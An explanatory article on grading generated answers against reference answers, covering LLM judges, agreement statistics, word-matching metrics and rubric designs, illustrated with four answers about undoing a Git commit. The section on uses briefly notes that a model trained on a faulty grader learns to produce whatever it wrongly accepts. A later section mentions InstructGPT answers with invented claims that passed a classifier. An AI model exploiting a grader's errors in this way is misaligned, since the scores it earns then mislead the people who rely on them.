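# Grading Short Generated Answers Against a Reference Answer, and the Problem of Tutorial-Style Text

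## What does it mean to grade an answer against a reference?

Reference-based grading means judging an answer by comparing it with one that someone has already accepted as correct. Teachers do this when they mark short exam answers against a key. Researchers and companies now grade the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the same way. Because there are thousands of answers to grade, a second language model often does the marking.

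Grading against a reference involves a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a grader. The people running the test take the reference answer as correct, and the grader marks the candidate answer. The grader can be a formula that counts shared words, a classifier trained on marked examples, a language model or a person. Papers usually call a language-model grader an "LLM judge". Many set-ups add a rubric, meaning written criteria for earning each mark or a list of points an answer must contain. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a science question, the reference answer, the rubric and a student's answer in a single prompt.

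A grader can output a verdict, which is a category such as correct or incorrect, or a score, which is a number on a stated scale such as 1 to 5. Some graders also write feedback explaining the score. Verdicts can have more than two values, which gives the student more information but also gives the grader more ways to be wrong. Deng and colleagues ran their grader with two, three and five labels, and the five-label scheme separates answers that are correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. The grader matched the human label on 76% of answers when it used two labels and 57% when it used five.

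Course grading is the oldest use. Developers also need it for benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which they compare models, whenever the answers are free text. A company that runs a question-answering system over its own manuals may keep a list of questions with approved answers and rerun it after every change. The newest use is in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that received higher rewards. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used one grader both to compare models on a benchmark of how-to procedures and to supply the reward in training. A faulty grader misranks models on a benchmark, but in training the model can learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly accepts.

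### An example: undoing a Git commit

Git is a program that programmers use to record successive versions of their files, called commits. Before committing, a programmer stages changes by marking the ones to include in the next commit. HEAD is Git's name for the current commit, normally the latest one, and HEAD~1 is the commit before it.

Suppose the question is how to undo the last Git commit but keep the changes, and the reference answer is "Run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`; the commit is removed and the changes stay staged." A close variant of this question has 22,674 votes and 92 answers in Kiwix's *Questions tagged undo*, an archived page of the programming forum Stack Overflow. Here are four candidate answers.

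- Candidate A: "`git reset --soft HEAD~1`"
- Candidate B: "First run `git log` and check that the commit you want to undo is the latest one. Then run `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. Run `git status` to confirm: your changes should appear under 'Changes to be committed'. If you have already pushed the commit to a shared repository, don't do this, because other people may have built on it."
- Candidate C: the same text as B, with `--hard` in place of `--soft`.
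- Candidate D: "`git reset HEAD~1`"

A good grader accepts A because it gives the command in the reference and the question asks for nothing more. If the rubric also requires an explanation, a grader could take points off A for being terse, but not for being wrong.

B deserves the same verdict, even though most of its words have no counterpart in the reference. The extra material doesn't contradict the reference, and the warning is consistent with the advice in Git's manual not to throw away commits already given to someone else. A and B are equal on correctness, so whether B should *score* higher depends on what else, if anything, the score is meant to measure.

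C differs from B by one word, and a good grader rejects it. According to the manual, `--hard` resets the files on disk as well as the staging area, and discards any changes to tracked files since the target commit, which are the changes the reader asked to keep. An expert could still recover the committed work, since Git stores the old position under the name ORIG_HEAD, but C doesn't explain how to recover it, and any edits the reader hadn't committed are gone. The confirmation step also fails, because `git status` will no longer list the changes. Feedback matters more here than elsewhere in the example, because C is almost entirely right and a note that `--hard` deletes the work would help its writer more than a bare "incorrect".

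D is debatable. Without a flag, `git reset` defaults to `--mixed`, which leaves the files alone but, in the newer wording of Git's manual, updates the index "so nothing will be staged". The changes therefore survive, as the question requires, but they don't stay staged, as they do in the reference. Whether D is correct depends on whether the second half of the reference is a requirement or only a description of what that particular command happens to do. The manual gives some support for leniency, because its recipe for returning to an interrupted job is a soft reset followed by a plain `git reset`, which leaves the changes kept and unstaged, the same result D produces in one step. A reader who used D would have to stage the files again.

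On balance, the question should take priority over the reference, so D should pass, with feedback that mentions the staging. D would fail if a rubric listed staging as a required point. Two careful people could still disagree about D, and a more capable grader would not resolve the disagreement, because it arises from a reference that is more specific than the question.

### Tutorial-style text

B and C are short examples of tutorial-style text, which explains in order to teach and usually adds ordered steps, examples and background to the bare answer. Chang and colleagues describe web pages of this kind as dense in explicitly ordered, imperative steps, which is why they took their procedures from such pages.

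People often ask chatbots for this sort of help. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing make up nearly 80% of them. Co-author David Deming gives a breakdown in a newsletter post, *chatgpt really does offer mundane* (2025). Practical guidance is the largest group, at 28.3% of messages, and tutoring and teaching alone accounts for 10.2%. How-to advice adds another 8.5%, a figure that Chang and colleagues take from the same research, which brings the total for tutoring and how-to advice to almost one message in five.

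The share depends on which conversations are sampled. Chang and colleagues found that how-to advice made up 3.4% to 5.5% of chats in two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that practical guidance makes up 14.7% of the Australian conversations in WildChat, compared with 28.8% for ChatGPT globally. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 complete conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found a breakdown close to OpenAI's global one, with practical guidance again the largest category. They suggest that the numbers are lower in the public collections because the people in them chose to use a non-standard interface or to share their chats, which tilts those samples towards technical users.

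All of these figures count requests, and a how-to request can get a one-line reply. They may also miss questions like the one about Git, which a classifier could well label as computer programming, a separate topic with 4.2% of messages in Deming's account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only individual accounts and excludes Codex, the company's coding product, so by OpenAI's description it probably underrepresents technical use. How-to and teaching requests are clearly common, but these figures don't give a reliable count of technical tutorials.

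### Checking the grader

A grader must itself be tested, usually by having people mark a sample of answers and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, or accuracy, which is the share of answers on which the two match.

Raw agreement combines two kinds of error that sensitivity and specificity measure separately. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Failing B for being long lowers a grader's sensitivity, while passing C because it looks like B lowers its specificity. When Chang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the majority verdict of three people on 200 procedures, it agreed on 82.4% of those that the people had passed (sensitivity) and 83.7% of those that they had failed (specificity). A paper that treats failure as the thing to detect will swap the two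 names. The mean of the two is balanced accuracy, which *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reports when one label is much more common than the other.

Their paper also gives the standard warning that raw agreement can be high by chance. Suppose two graders each mark 95% of answers correct and 5% wrong, at random and independently of each other. They will both say "correct" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of answers and both say "wrong" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5% by chance. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly worse than chance, even though it looks high.

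Actual counts make the problem plainer. Take 100 answers, of which a teacher passes 95 and fails 5, and a language model that also passes 95 and fails 5. If the two agree on 90 answers, the table can be filled in only one way:

| | Model passes | Model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 90 | 5 |
| Teacher fails | 5 | 0 |

The model's sensitivity is 90 out of 95, or about 95%. Its specificity is zero because it accepted every wrong answer (every C).

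Chance-corrected statistics guard against this. Cohen's kappa, for two graders who assign categories, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement comes from how often each grader uses each label. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. For the table above it is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A grader that simply passed everything would agree with the teacher 95% of the time and have a kappa of exactly 0.

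The agreement expected by chance also depends on the number of labels. It is 50% with two equally common labels and 33% with three, so raw percentages from different labelling schemes are hard to compare. In the study by Deng and colleagues, accuracy fell from 76% with two labels to 57% with five, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 51% with two labels and 35% with five. The grader did worse with five labels even after adjusting for chance, so the extra labels were harder to apply.

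Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the proportion of correct answers even when the grader stays the same. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 on a test where half the answers are correct, but about 0.43 on a test where 95% are correct. Both values are right, but a reader who saw only the kappas would think they came from two graders of very different quality. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately would prevent this mistake, since both are 90% on each test.

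Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer it to kappa because it allows any number of graders, handles missing marks and lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. A nominal distance weighs all disagreements equally, which suits verdicts like correct and incorrect, while an ordinal distance counts a one-point gap on a 1 to 5 scale less than a three-point gap. Haldar and Hockenmaier give 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement, and they also use alpha to measure a grader's agreement with itself on repeated runs.

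For numerical scores, many studies report correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1 and makes sense only when the marks have an order. Deng and colleagues chose not to use it for their five labels because "contradictory" ranks neither above nor below "irrelevant".

Even on a proper scale, correlation doesn't reflect a constant gap between two graders. Suppose a teacher gives the Git candidates A, B, C and D the scores 5, 5, 2 and 4, and a language model gives them 4, 4, 1 and 3. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the two graders give different scores to every answer. The model is one point more severe throughout, where severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others on the same answers. Krippendorff's alpha is lowered by this gap, and is 0.75 here when the distance between scores is their squared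 difference.

The gap doesn't affect how the four candidates rank, because both graders put them in the same order. It matters when a score is compared with a fixed pass mark or with another grader's score. If the pass mark is 4, for example, D passes on the teacher's score but fails on the model's.

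## How do scores based on matching words work, and where do they fail?

The simplest graders are formulas that compare the words in the candidate with the words in the reference. They take almost no compute to run and, unlike a language model, always give the same answer the same score. They ignore what the words mean.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match gives a candidate 1 if it is identical to one of the reference answers and 0 if it isn't. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, or tokens. It treats each answer as a bag of tokens, in which order doesn't matter but repetition does, and combines two fractions:

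precision = shared tokens / tokens in the candidate

recall = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last line simplifies to twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the two answers. If there are several references, the candidate's score is the highest it gets against any one of them.

Exact match and F1 took their current form in *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset whose answers are short phrases from a passage. Exact match is strict even for answers this short. When *SQuAD* compared one person's answers with other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly, although the average F1 was 86.8%. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person answered "monsoon trough" and another answered "movement of the monsoon trough".

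To score the Git candidates, we use the usual tokenisation, which puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and splits the text at spaces. `--soft` becomes "soft" and `HEAD~1` becomes "head1". The reference then has 12 tokens: run, git, reset, soft, head1, commit, is, removed, and, changes, stay, staged.

| Candidate | Correct? | Tokens | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
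|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bare command) | yes | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B (tutorial, `--soft`) | yes | 55 | 9 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| C (tutorial, `--hard`) | no | 55 | 8 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| D (no flag) | debatable | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Exact match gives all four candidates 0, including A. Token F1 puts C only 0.03 below B because the word in C that destroys the reader's work is just one of 55 tokens. B has the highest recall, but 46 of its tokens have no match in the reference, which lowers its precision to 0.16 and its F1 below D's.

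A short wrong answer scores higher than B. The bare command `git reset --hard HEAD~1` shares three of its four tokens with the reference and scores 0.375, so any pass mark low enough to accept B would also accept a command that deletes the changes. Adding references doesn't solve this. If the test's owner adds the bare `--soft` command as a second reference, A gets full marks on both measures, but B stays at 0.27 while the bare `--hard` command rises to 0.75.

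Word-matching scores also misjudge answers to ordinary questions. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) cite a question about typical weather in Southern California, where the reference is "infrequent rain" and the wrong answer "rain" scores 0.67. For a question about whether Tesla graduated from university, the answer "He never graduated from the university" scores 0 against the reference "no". In the same paper, human raters judged thousands of answers that had failed exact match and accepted 55% of them as equivalent to the reference.

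### ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore

Token F1 ignores word order, which ROUGE-L takes into account. In 2004 Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed it with several related measures for grading summaries. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words,

recall R = LCS / m

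precision P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

where β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1 the two count equally, and with a very large β only recall matters, which was the setting in the summarisation contests that Lin describes. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentence "police kill the gunman" scores 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, with β = 1. A plain count of shared words would put them level.

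Word order doesn't help with B and C, which have the same order. Their longest common subsequences with the Git reference are six and five tokens, so they score 0.18 and 0.15.

BLEU is older and comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as a cheap substitute for human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. It calculates precision, the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference, for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. A word counts only as often as it appears in a reference, so extra repetitions of "the" earn nothing. Because precision alone would favour very short output, BLEU also multiplies the result by a penalty for candidates shorter than the reference.

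On the Git tokens, A scores 0.14 and B scores 0.07. C and D both score 0, but only because neither shares a run of four words with the reference, so the zero for C should not count as a success.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) matches words by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical. It uses BERT, a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers (an embedding) reflecting its meaning in context. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Precision is the average similarity between each candidate token and its closest match in the reference. Recall is the average similarity between each reference token and its closest match in the candidate, and F1 combines the two as before.

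This gives credit for synonyms, but words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. *PEDANTS* (Li, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) found that embedding-based graders often accepted "left" for "right" and "king" for "queen". "Soft" and "hard" are a similar pair, and in B and C averaging over 55 tokens would also hide the difference between them. On Bulian and colleagues' test answers, BERTScore's verdicts matched the human raters' 70.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% for token F1. The pass mark for each was tuned on training data.

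### Classifiers trained to judge equivalence

Another approach is to train a small model, called an answer-equivalence classifier, on answers that someone has already graded. The classifier takes the reference, the candidate and usually the question as input, and estimates whether the candidate can replace the reference.

Bulian and colleagues built the classifier BEM (BERT matching) by training BERT on 9,090 human-rated examples from SQuAD. The raters accepted a candidate if it conveyed at least the information in the reference, left out nothing important and added nothing misleading or superfluous. BEM agreed with raters on 89.7% of the test answers. Token F1 agreed on 76.0% with its default pass mark of 0.5, and using the tuned pass mark closes almost half of that gap. BEM's training answers were short phrases taken from passages, and Bulian and colleagues warn that equivalence between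 long answers may be harder to determine. The raters' rule against superfluous material might even count against B.

PEDANTS is even smaller. Li and colleagues adapted the rules that judges use in quiz competitions and on the television show *Jeopardy!* into seven rules for written answers. One accepts well-known aliases, another requires exact dates, and a third allows extra detail that doesn't contradict the answer. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have a token F1 of 0.5, but only the first is correct under these rules.

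PEDANTS first predicts the type of question and the rule that applies. It then feeds those predictions, the token scores and weighted word counts into a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that outputs a probability. The training data were BEM's examples plus new ones that GPT-4 wrote and labelled from a handful of handwritten cases. PEDANTS graded 10,000 answers in one minute on an ordinary processor, while GPT-4 took 140 minutes and cost about $120. PEDANTS ranked every pair of models in the same order as human judges on four of six datasets. Its main weakness is vocabulary. When a word such as "chilly" is missing from its training data, it relies on little more than token matching.

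In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the most recent of the three, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained EuroBERT, an encoder (a model that reads and classifies text but doesn't write it) with 210 million parameters. They used about a million triplets of question, candidate and reference, each labeled correct or incorrect by a much larger language model, Nemotron-Super. Training took about 20 GPU hours. Grading takes about 0.2 seconds per answer on a laptop processor, or a little over half an hour for 10,000 answers.

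The baseline in their tests was a regular expression, a text pattern that extracts whatever follows "Final answer:", combined with a matching rule suited to the task.

| Type of question | Pattern matching | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% |
| Answer found in a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% |

These accuracies are close to those of language-model graders with 12 to 14 billion parameters. The accuracies measure agreement with Nemotron-Super, which also supplied the training labels, so the encoder may have learned some of that model's mistakes and been marked correct for repeating them. Such mistakes can't be common on these tasks, since human annotators agreed with Nemotron-Super 97.5% of the time. All the questions had objectively checkable answers, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave open-ended text and code generation to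 future work. The results therefore don't show how well the encoder would grade B.

### How researchers came to distrust word matching

Word matching suited systems that copied a phrase out of a passage. It became a problem when systems began to write their own answers.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, worked on ELI5, a dataset of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Their system topped the public leaderboard, which used ROUGE-L to measure the quality of the answers. They then scored some texts that could not be good answers, along with the human references themselves. On the validation questions the scores, multiplied by 100, were:

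| Text graded | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier answering system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human reference, graded against the others | 21.2 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |

Copying out the question scored 20.0, higher than both earlier systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. But volunteers who compared the new system's answers with the human ones preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The human references may score lower because Reddit users can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them, which reduces the overlap, but this doesn't explain the copied question's high score.

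Krishna and colleagues copied the question five times because longer output raises ROUGE-L on this dataset, whereas extra length lowered B's score. The difference is probably due to the length of the references. Nearly every extra word lowers precision without raising recall when the reference is 12 tokens long, but when the reference is a paragraph, extra words continue to match and recall rises faster than precision falls.

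Matching might still work for factual questions, which are less open-ended than ELI5 questions. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 301 questions from NQ-open, a standard benchmark. Twelve systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers, who could use a search engine, judged each answer without knowing which system wrote it or whether it was a reference answer. A third settled the 202 disagreements.

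InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match when it answered without examples, the lowest of the twelve systems. Human judges scored it at 71.4%. With 64 worked examples in its prompt, it scored 33.9% by exact match and 75.8% by human judgment. This put it first in the human ranking, where the leader by exact match came joint second with 73.1%.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The ranking from exact match had a tau of 0.23 with the human ranking, compared with 0.37 for token F1 and 0.70 for BEM. Exact match rejected 493 answers that the judges accepted. About half expressed a reference answer in different words, and most of the rest answered questions with several valid answers or gave a different level of detail, such as a year instead of a full date.

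BEM recovered more than half of these answers, but it also accepted some wrong ones, which is a more worrying error. InstructGPT tended to write long statements with extra information, some of it invented. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong answers containing claims that no source supported, and BEM accepted 18 of them.

The problem persists with newer models. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 models on 15 tasks, pattern matching moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places in the rankings on multiple-choice questions and moved the much smaller Gemma-3 4B up six. On questions about a passage, Gemma-3 4B followed the required format almost perfectly but still lost 31 points of accuracy, largely because its answers were wordier than the references.

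### Where word matching is still useful

Researchers have kept using these measures. Li and colleagues found that 12 of 14 papers from 2022 to 2024 that trained question-answering models used exact match or token F1. BERTScore is also still used, for instance in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a study of air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires.

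Word matching works better as a first check before a language-model grader. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) grades answers to search questions this way. It first compares the extracted answer with a list of accepted answers. Only answers that don't match go to a language model, which can accept a correct answer in different words. For a benchmark with long free-form answers, the paper uses the language model as the main grader.

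It makes sense to check for an exact match first and give only the misses to a language model, because a match is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct than a miss is that it's wrong. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found that exact match missed 42% of correct answers but accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. If a language model accepted 90% of the correct answers that exact match missed, the two checks together would accept 58% + 0.9 × 42%, or about 96%, of correct answers, without running the model on the 58% that matched. As long as exact match accepts no wrong answers, using it first doesn't lower specificity.

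Adding an encoder to pattern matching helps little if a failed match still counts as final. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a hybrid that called their encoder only when the pattern found no answer to extract. If the pattern extracted an answer that didn't match the reference, the hybrid marked it wrong. On questions about a passage, the hybrid reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for pattern matching alone and 89.2% for the encoder alone.

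For the Git question, a developer could search each answer for the exact string `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. This check accepts A and B and rejects C, which scored almost the same as B on token F1. It also rejects D, and it would accept an answer that quoted the command only to warn against it. Full exact match is safer, but none of the four candidates pass it, so a language model would have to grade them all.

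## How does a language model grade an answer and give it a score?

A language-model grader reads the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, then writes its judgment as text. A program converts that text into a verdict or a number. The grader can accept a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but what it accepts depends heavily on its instructions.

### One grading call

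A grading call starts from a template, a fixed text with gaps for the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a project on mobile network security, uses a typical template, which contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and a rubric, always in that order. The rubric lists points the answer must mention and points it must not. The grader is Gemma-4-31B-IT, which comes from a different model family than the models that wrote the candidate answers.

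For the Git question, the "must not mention" list might include `--hard`. Taken literally, that entry would penalise an answer that warns against `--hard`, as an exact string search can. "Must not recommend `--hard`" is better, and a language model can apply it because it processes the whole sentence.

The prompt also specifies the form of the reply, such as a single letter, a number between tags or a short piece of JSON (a text format with named fields). The model writes the reply one token at a time, picking each according to probabilities it calculates from all the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token, and graders usually run at a low temperature. Each call starts afresh, so the model can't compare an answer with those it graded in earlier calls.

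A program then searches the grader's reply for the expected pattern. If it finds none, *AutoSec-RAN* retries up to three times and then leaves the answer out of the average. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), which uses GPT-5-mini as the grader, counts the answer as "not attempted" instead. That lowers the score of the model being graded for a mistake the grader made. Leaving answers out is fairer to the model, but it can distort the average if one kind of answer, such as very long ones, causes most of the failures.

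### Verdicts with two, three or four values

The best-known verdict prompt comes from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines three verdicts. An answer is correct if it contains the whole reference and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even in a hedged way. It is not attempted if it leaves out some of the reference without contradicting it. The prompt includes example answers for each verdict, all to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The grading model must reply with only the letter A, B or C.

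The examples show how to grade answers that the definitions don't clearly cover. "Malia." counts as incorrect, although it contradicts nothing, probably because it reads as a complete answer and so implies that there is only one child. An answer that names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted.

Under one of the prompt's rules, a candidate needs to include only the part of the reference that answers the question. For example, "Season 7, Episode 20" is enough even if the reference also gives the episode's title. Candidate D, the Git command that keeps the changes but unstages them, passes under this rule because the question asked only to keep the changes. A strict grader could still treat the different command as a contradiction and fail D.

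In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the benchmark down to 1,000 questions and revised the grading prompt. To find answers that the old grader handled inconsistently, they had it grade each answer ten times at a high temperature and read the ones whose grades varied most. Many were correct answers with extra information, or numbers that were nearly right. Under the new prompt, which they ran on GPT-4.1, the grader judges only the direct answer and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference. An answer that mentions several possibilities must settle on one. For numbers, the reference now gives an acceptable range. For example, when the reference was 8,282 United Nations volunteers, the old grader rejected 8,333, which falls within the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

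Other current prompts treat extra material differently. *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter three-way prompt in which any added false claim makes an answer incorrect. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has its grader ignore any explanation in the candidate. Suppose B also included the false claim that `git log` makes a backup of the reader's files. B would pass under the rules of *SimpleQA Verified* and fail under those of *Cortex*. Both rules are reasonable, but a model's scores under the two aren't comparable.

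Some graders add a fourth verdict for partially correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses it for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the reference is 24.8. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the same four categories. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it matched manual grading better than GPT-5 and two other models did.

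A benchmark still has to combine its verdicts into one number. SimpleQA takes the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and calculates their harmonic mean. With c correct answers, i incorrect and n not attempted, this is

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues warn that this formula rewards a guess whenever the model is more than 50% sure, but the algebra gives a lower threshold. A guess raises the expected F if its probability of being right is greater than F/2. GPT-4o had an F of 38.4%, so it would have gained from any guess that was more than about 19% likely to be right.

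*AA-Omniscience* subtracts wrong answers instead:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Under this formula, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the original results, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first on the index with an accuracy of 36% because it guessed less. The formula therefore changed which model ranked first, even though the grader's verdicts were the same.

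### Scores on a scale

A numerical score can distinguish a small flaw from a serious one. The usual design for giving written feedback with a 1-to-5 score goes back to Prometheus, an open grading model from 2023. Its input included the question, the candidate answer, a reference answer that would earn a 5, and a description of what each score means. It wrote the feedback before the score. Its developers trained it on feedback and scores written by GPT-4 so that others could grade with their own rubrics without paying for GPT-4.

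Developers now often get the same behaviour by prompting a general-purpose model. *MM-OPERA* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images and text, gives its grader a reference, rules for five levels from 0 to 4, a fixed output format and examples of rated answers. Feng and colleagues compared their own method with a five-level grader of this kind, among other methods. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler prompt to get only a 1-to-5 rating in JSON, which is easy to parse but includes no feedback to check.

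McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, use Granite-4.0-H-Small, a model with 32 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 100 how consistent an answer is with the reference. If there are several references, they keep the highest rating, and they count the answer as correct if that rating is above 70. The prompt contains one example, rated 100, and doesn't describe what 70 means. That would be a problem for candidate C, which is consistent with the reference in almost everything except the word that deletes the reader's work. In their experiments, a yes-or-no grader led to much the same results as the 0-to-100 scale.

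Marking required points one by one gives a score whose origin is easier to see. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the common form, in which the grader sees one criterion at a time and answers true or false. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is

score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

A criterion with a negative weight describes something the answer should not do, and meeting it lowers the score. The grader can also mark all the criteria in one call, which takes less compute. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, using a single score from 0 to 5 for how well an answer covers the teaching points in an expert's reference.

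The last design uses the model's probabilities as well as its text. G-Eval, also from 2023, multiplied each possible score by the probability that the model would write it, and added the results:

score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose a grader gives one answer a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another answer 30%, 60% and 10% for the same scores. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.2 and 3.8. GPT-4 didn't expose its probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by sampling 20 replies. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) similarly averages scores from GPT-4o, but uses only three, each out of 100.

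### Two designs applied to the Git answers

The table below applies two of these designs to the four candidates. The scores and feedback illustrate what a careful grader could plausibly write; no model produced them.

The first design is a score from 1 to 5 with these levels:

- 5: does what the question asks, and nothing in it would mislead the reader
- 4: does what the question asks, with a minor difference from the reference
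- 3: uses the right method but leaves out a necessary step
- 2: is mostly right, but following it would cause harm
- 1: is wrong throughout or irrelevant

The second design has three required points. The command must remove the last commit (weight 1), keep the changes (weight 2) and leave them staged (weight 1).

| Candidate | Score from 1 to 5 | Required points |
|---|---|---|
| A (bare command) | 5: "The command matches the reference." | 4/4: "All three points met." |
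| B (tutorial, `--soft`) | 5: "Correct command, useful checks and a sound warning." | 4/4: "All three points met." |
| C (tutorial, `--hard`) | 2: "The steps are clear, but `--hard` deletes the changes the reader wants to keep." | 1/4: "Removes the commit, but the changes are neither kept nor staged." |
| D (no flag) | 4: "Keeps the changes but unstages them." | 3/4: "Removes the commit and keeps the changes, but they are not staged." |

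Both designs rank the answers in the same order. The feedback from the points grader is less informative about B, because the warning isn't on the list, and about C, because it doesn't name `--hard` as the cause. However, the points grader lets anyone who disagrees with D's score see exactly which point to remove.

Answer C still gets a quarter of the marks for removing the commit, which is too much for an answer that destroys work. Adding a fourth criterion, "deletes the reader's changes", with a weight of −1 would lower its score to 0.

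The points also need careful wording. They describe what the command does, so A meets all of them. If the third point were "the answer *states* that the changes stay staged", A would lose a mark because it doesn't include an explanation.

### Does feedback written before the score improve it?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Feedback can therefore change the score only if the model writes the feedback first. Feedback written after the score can explain or justify it, but the explanation may not match what led the model to it.

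Writing feedback before the score may help the model work through the answer. A grader that first writes out what each command in C does is more likely to notice that `--hard` discards the changes. Deng and colleagues cite earlier research in which writing out intermediate steps often helped models on reasoning-heavy tasks such as mathematics. But early feedback can also mislead the grader. If it begins by praising C's clear steps and confirmation check, it is more likely to give C a high score.

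Zhang and colleagues tested how the order of critique and verdict affects the grading of medical and scientific answers, using two graders, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. Each grader judged whether an answer met a criterion, and wrote its critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Putting the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. It also gave the best average results in 12 of 16 comparisons when the verdicts served as rewards for training another model. The advantage in training was largest with the smaller grader, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and they suggest that a weak grader's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Graders were most repeatable when they wrote no critique.

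These accuracies measure agreement with the majority verdict of three larger models, so they don't establish which order agrees best with people.

Some evidence supports the other order too. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, graders that wrote the critique first accepted fewer of the answers that met a criterion (lower sensitivity) but rejected more of those that didn't (higher specificity). Someone whose main worry is passing an answer like C might reasonably accept that trade.

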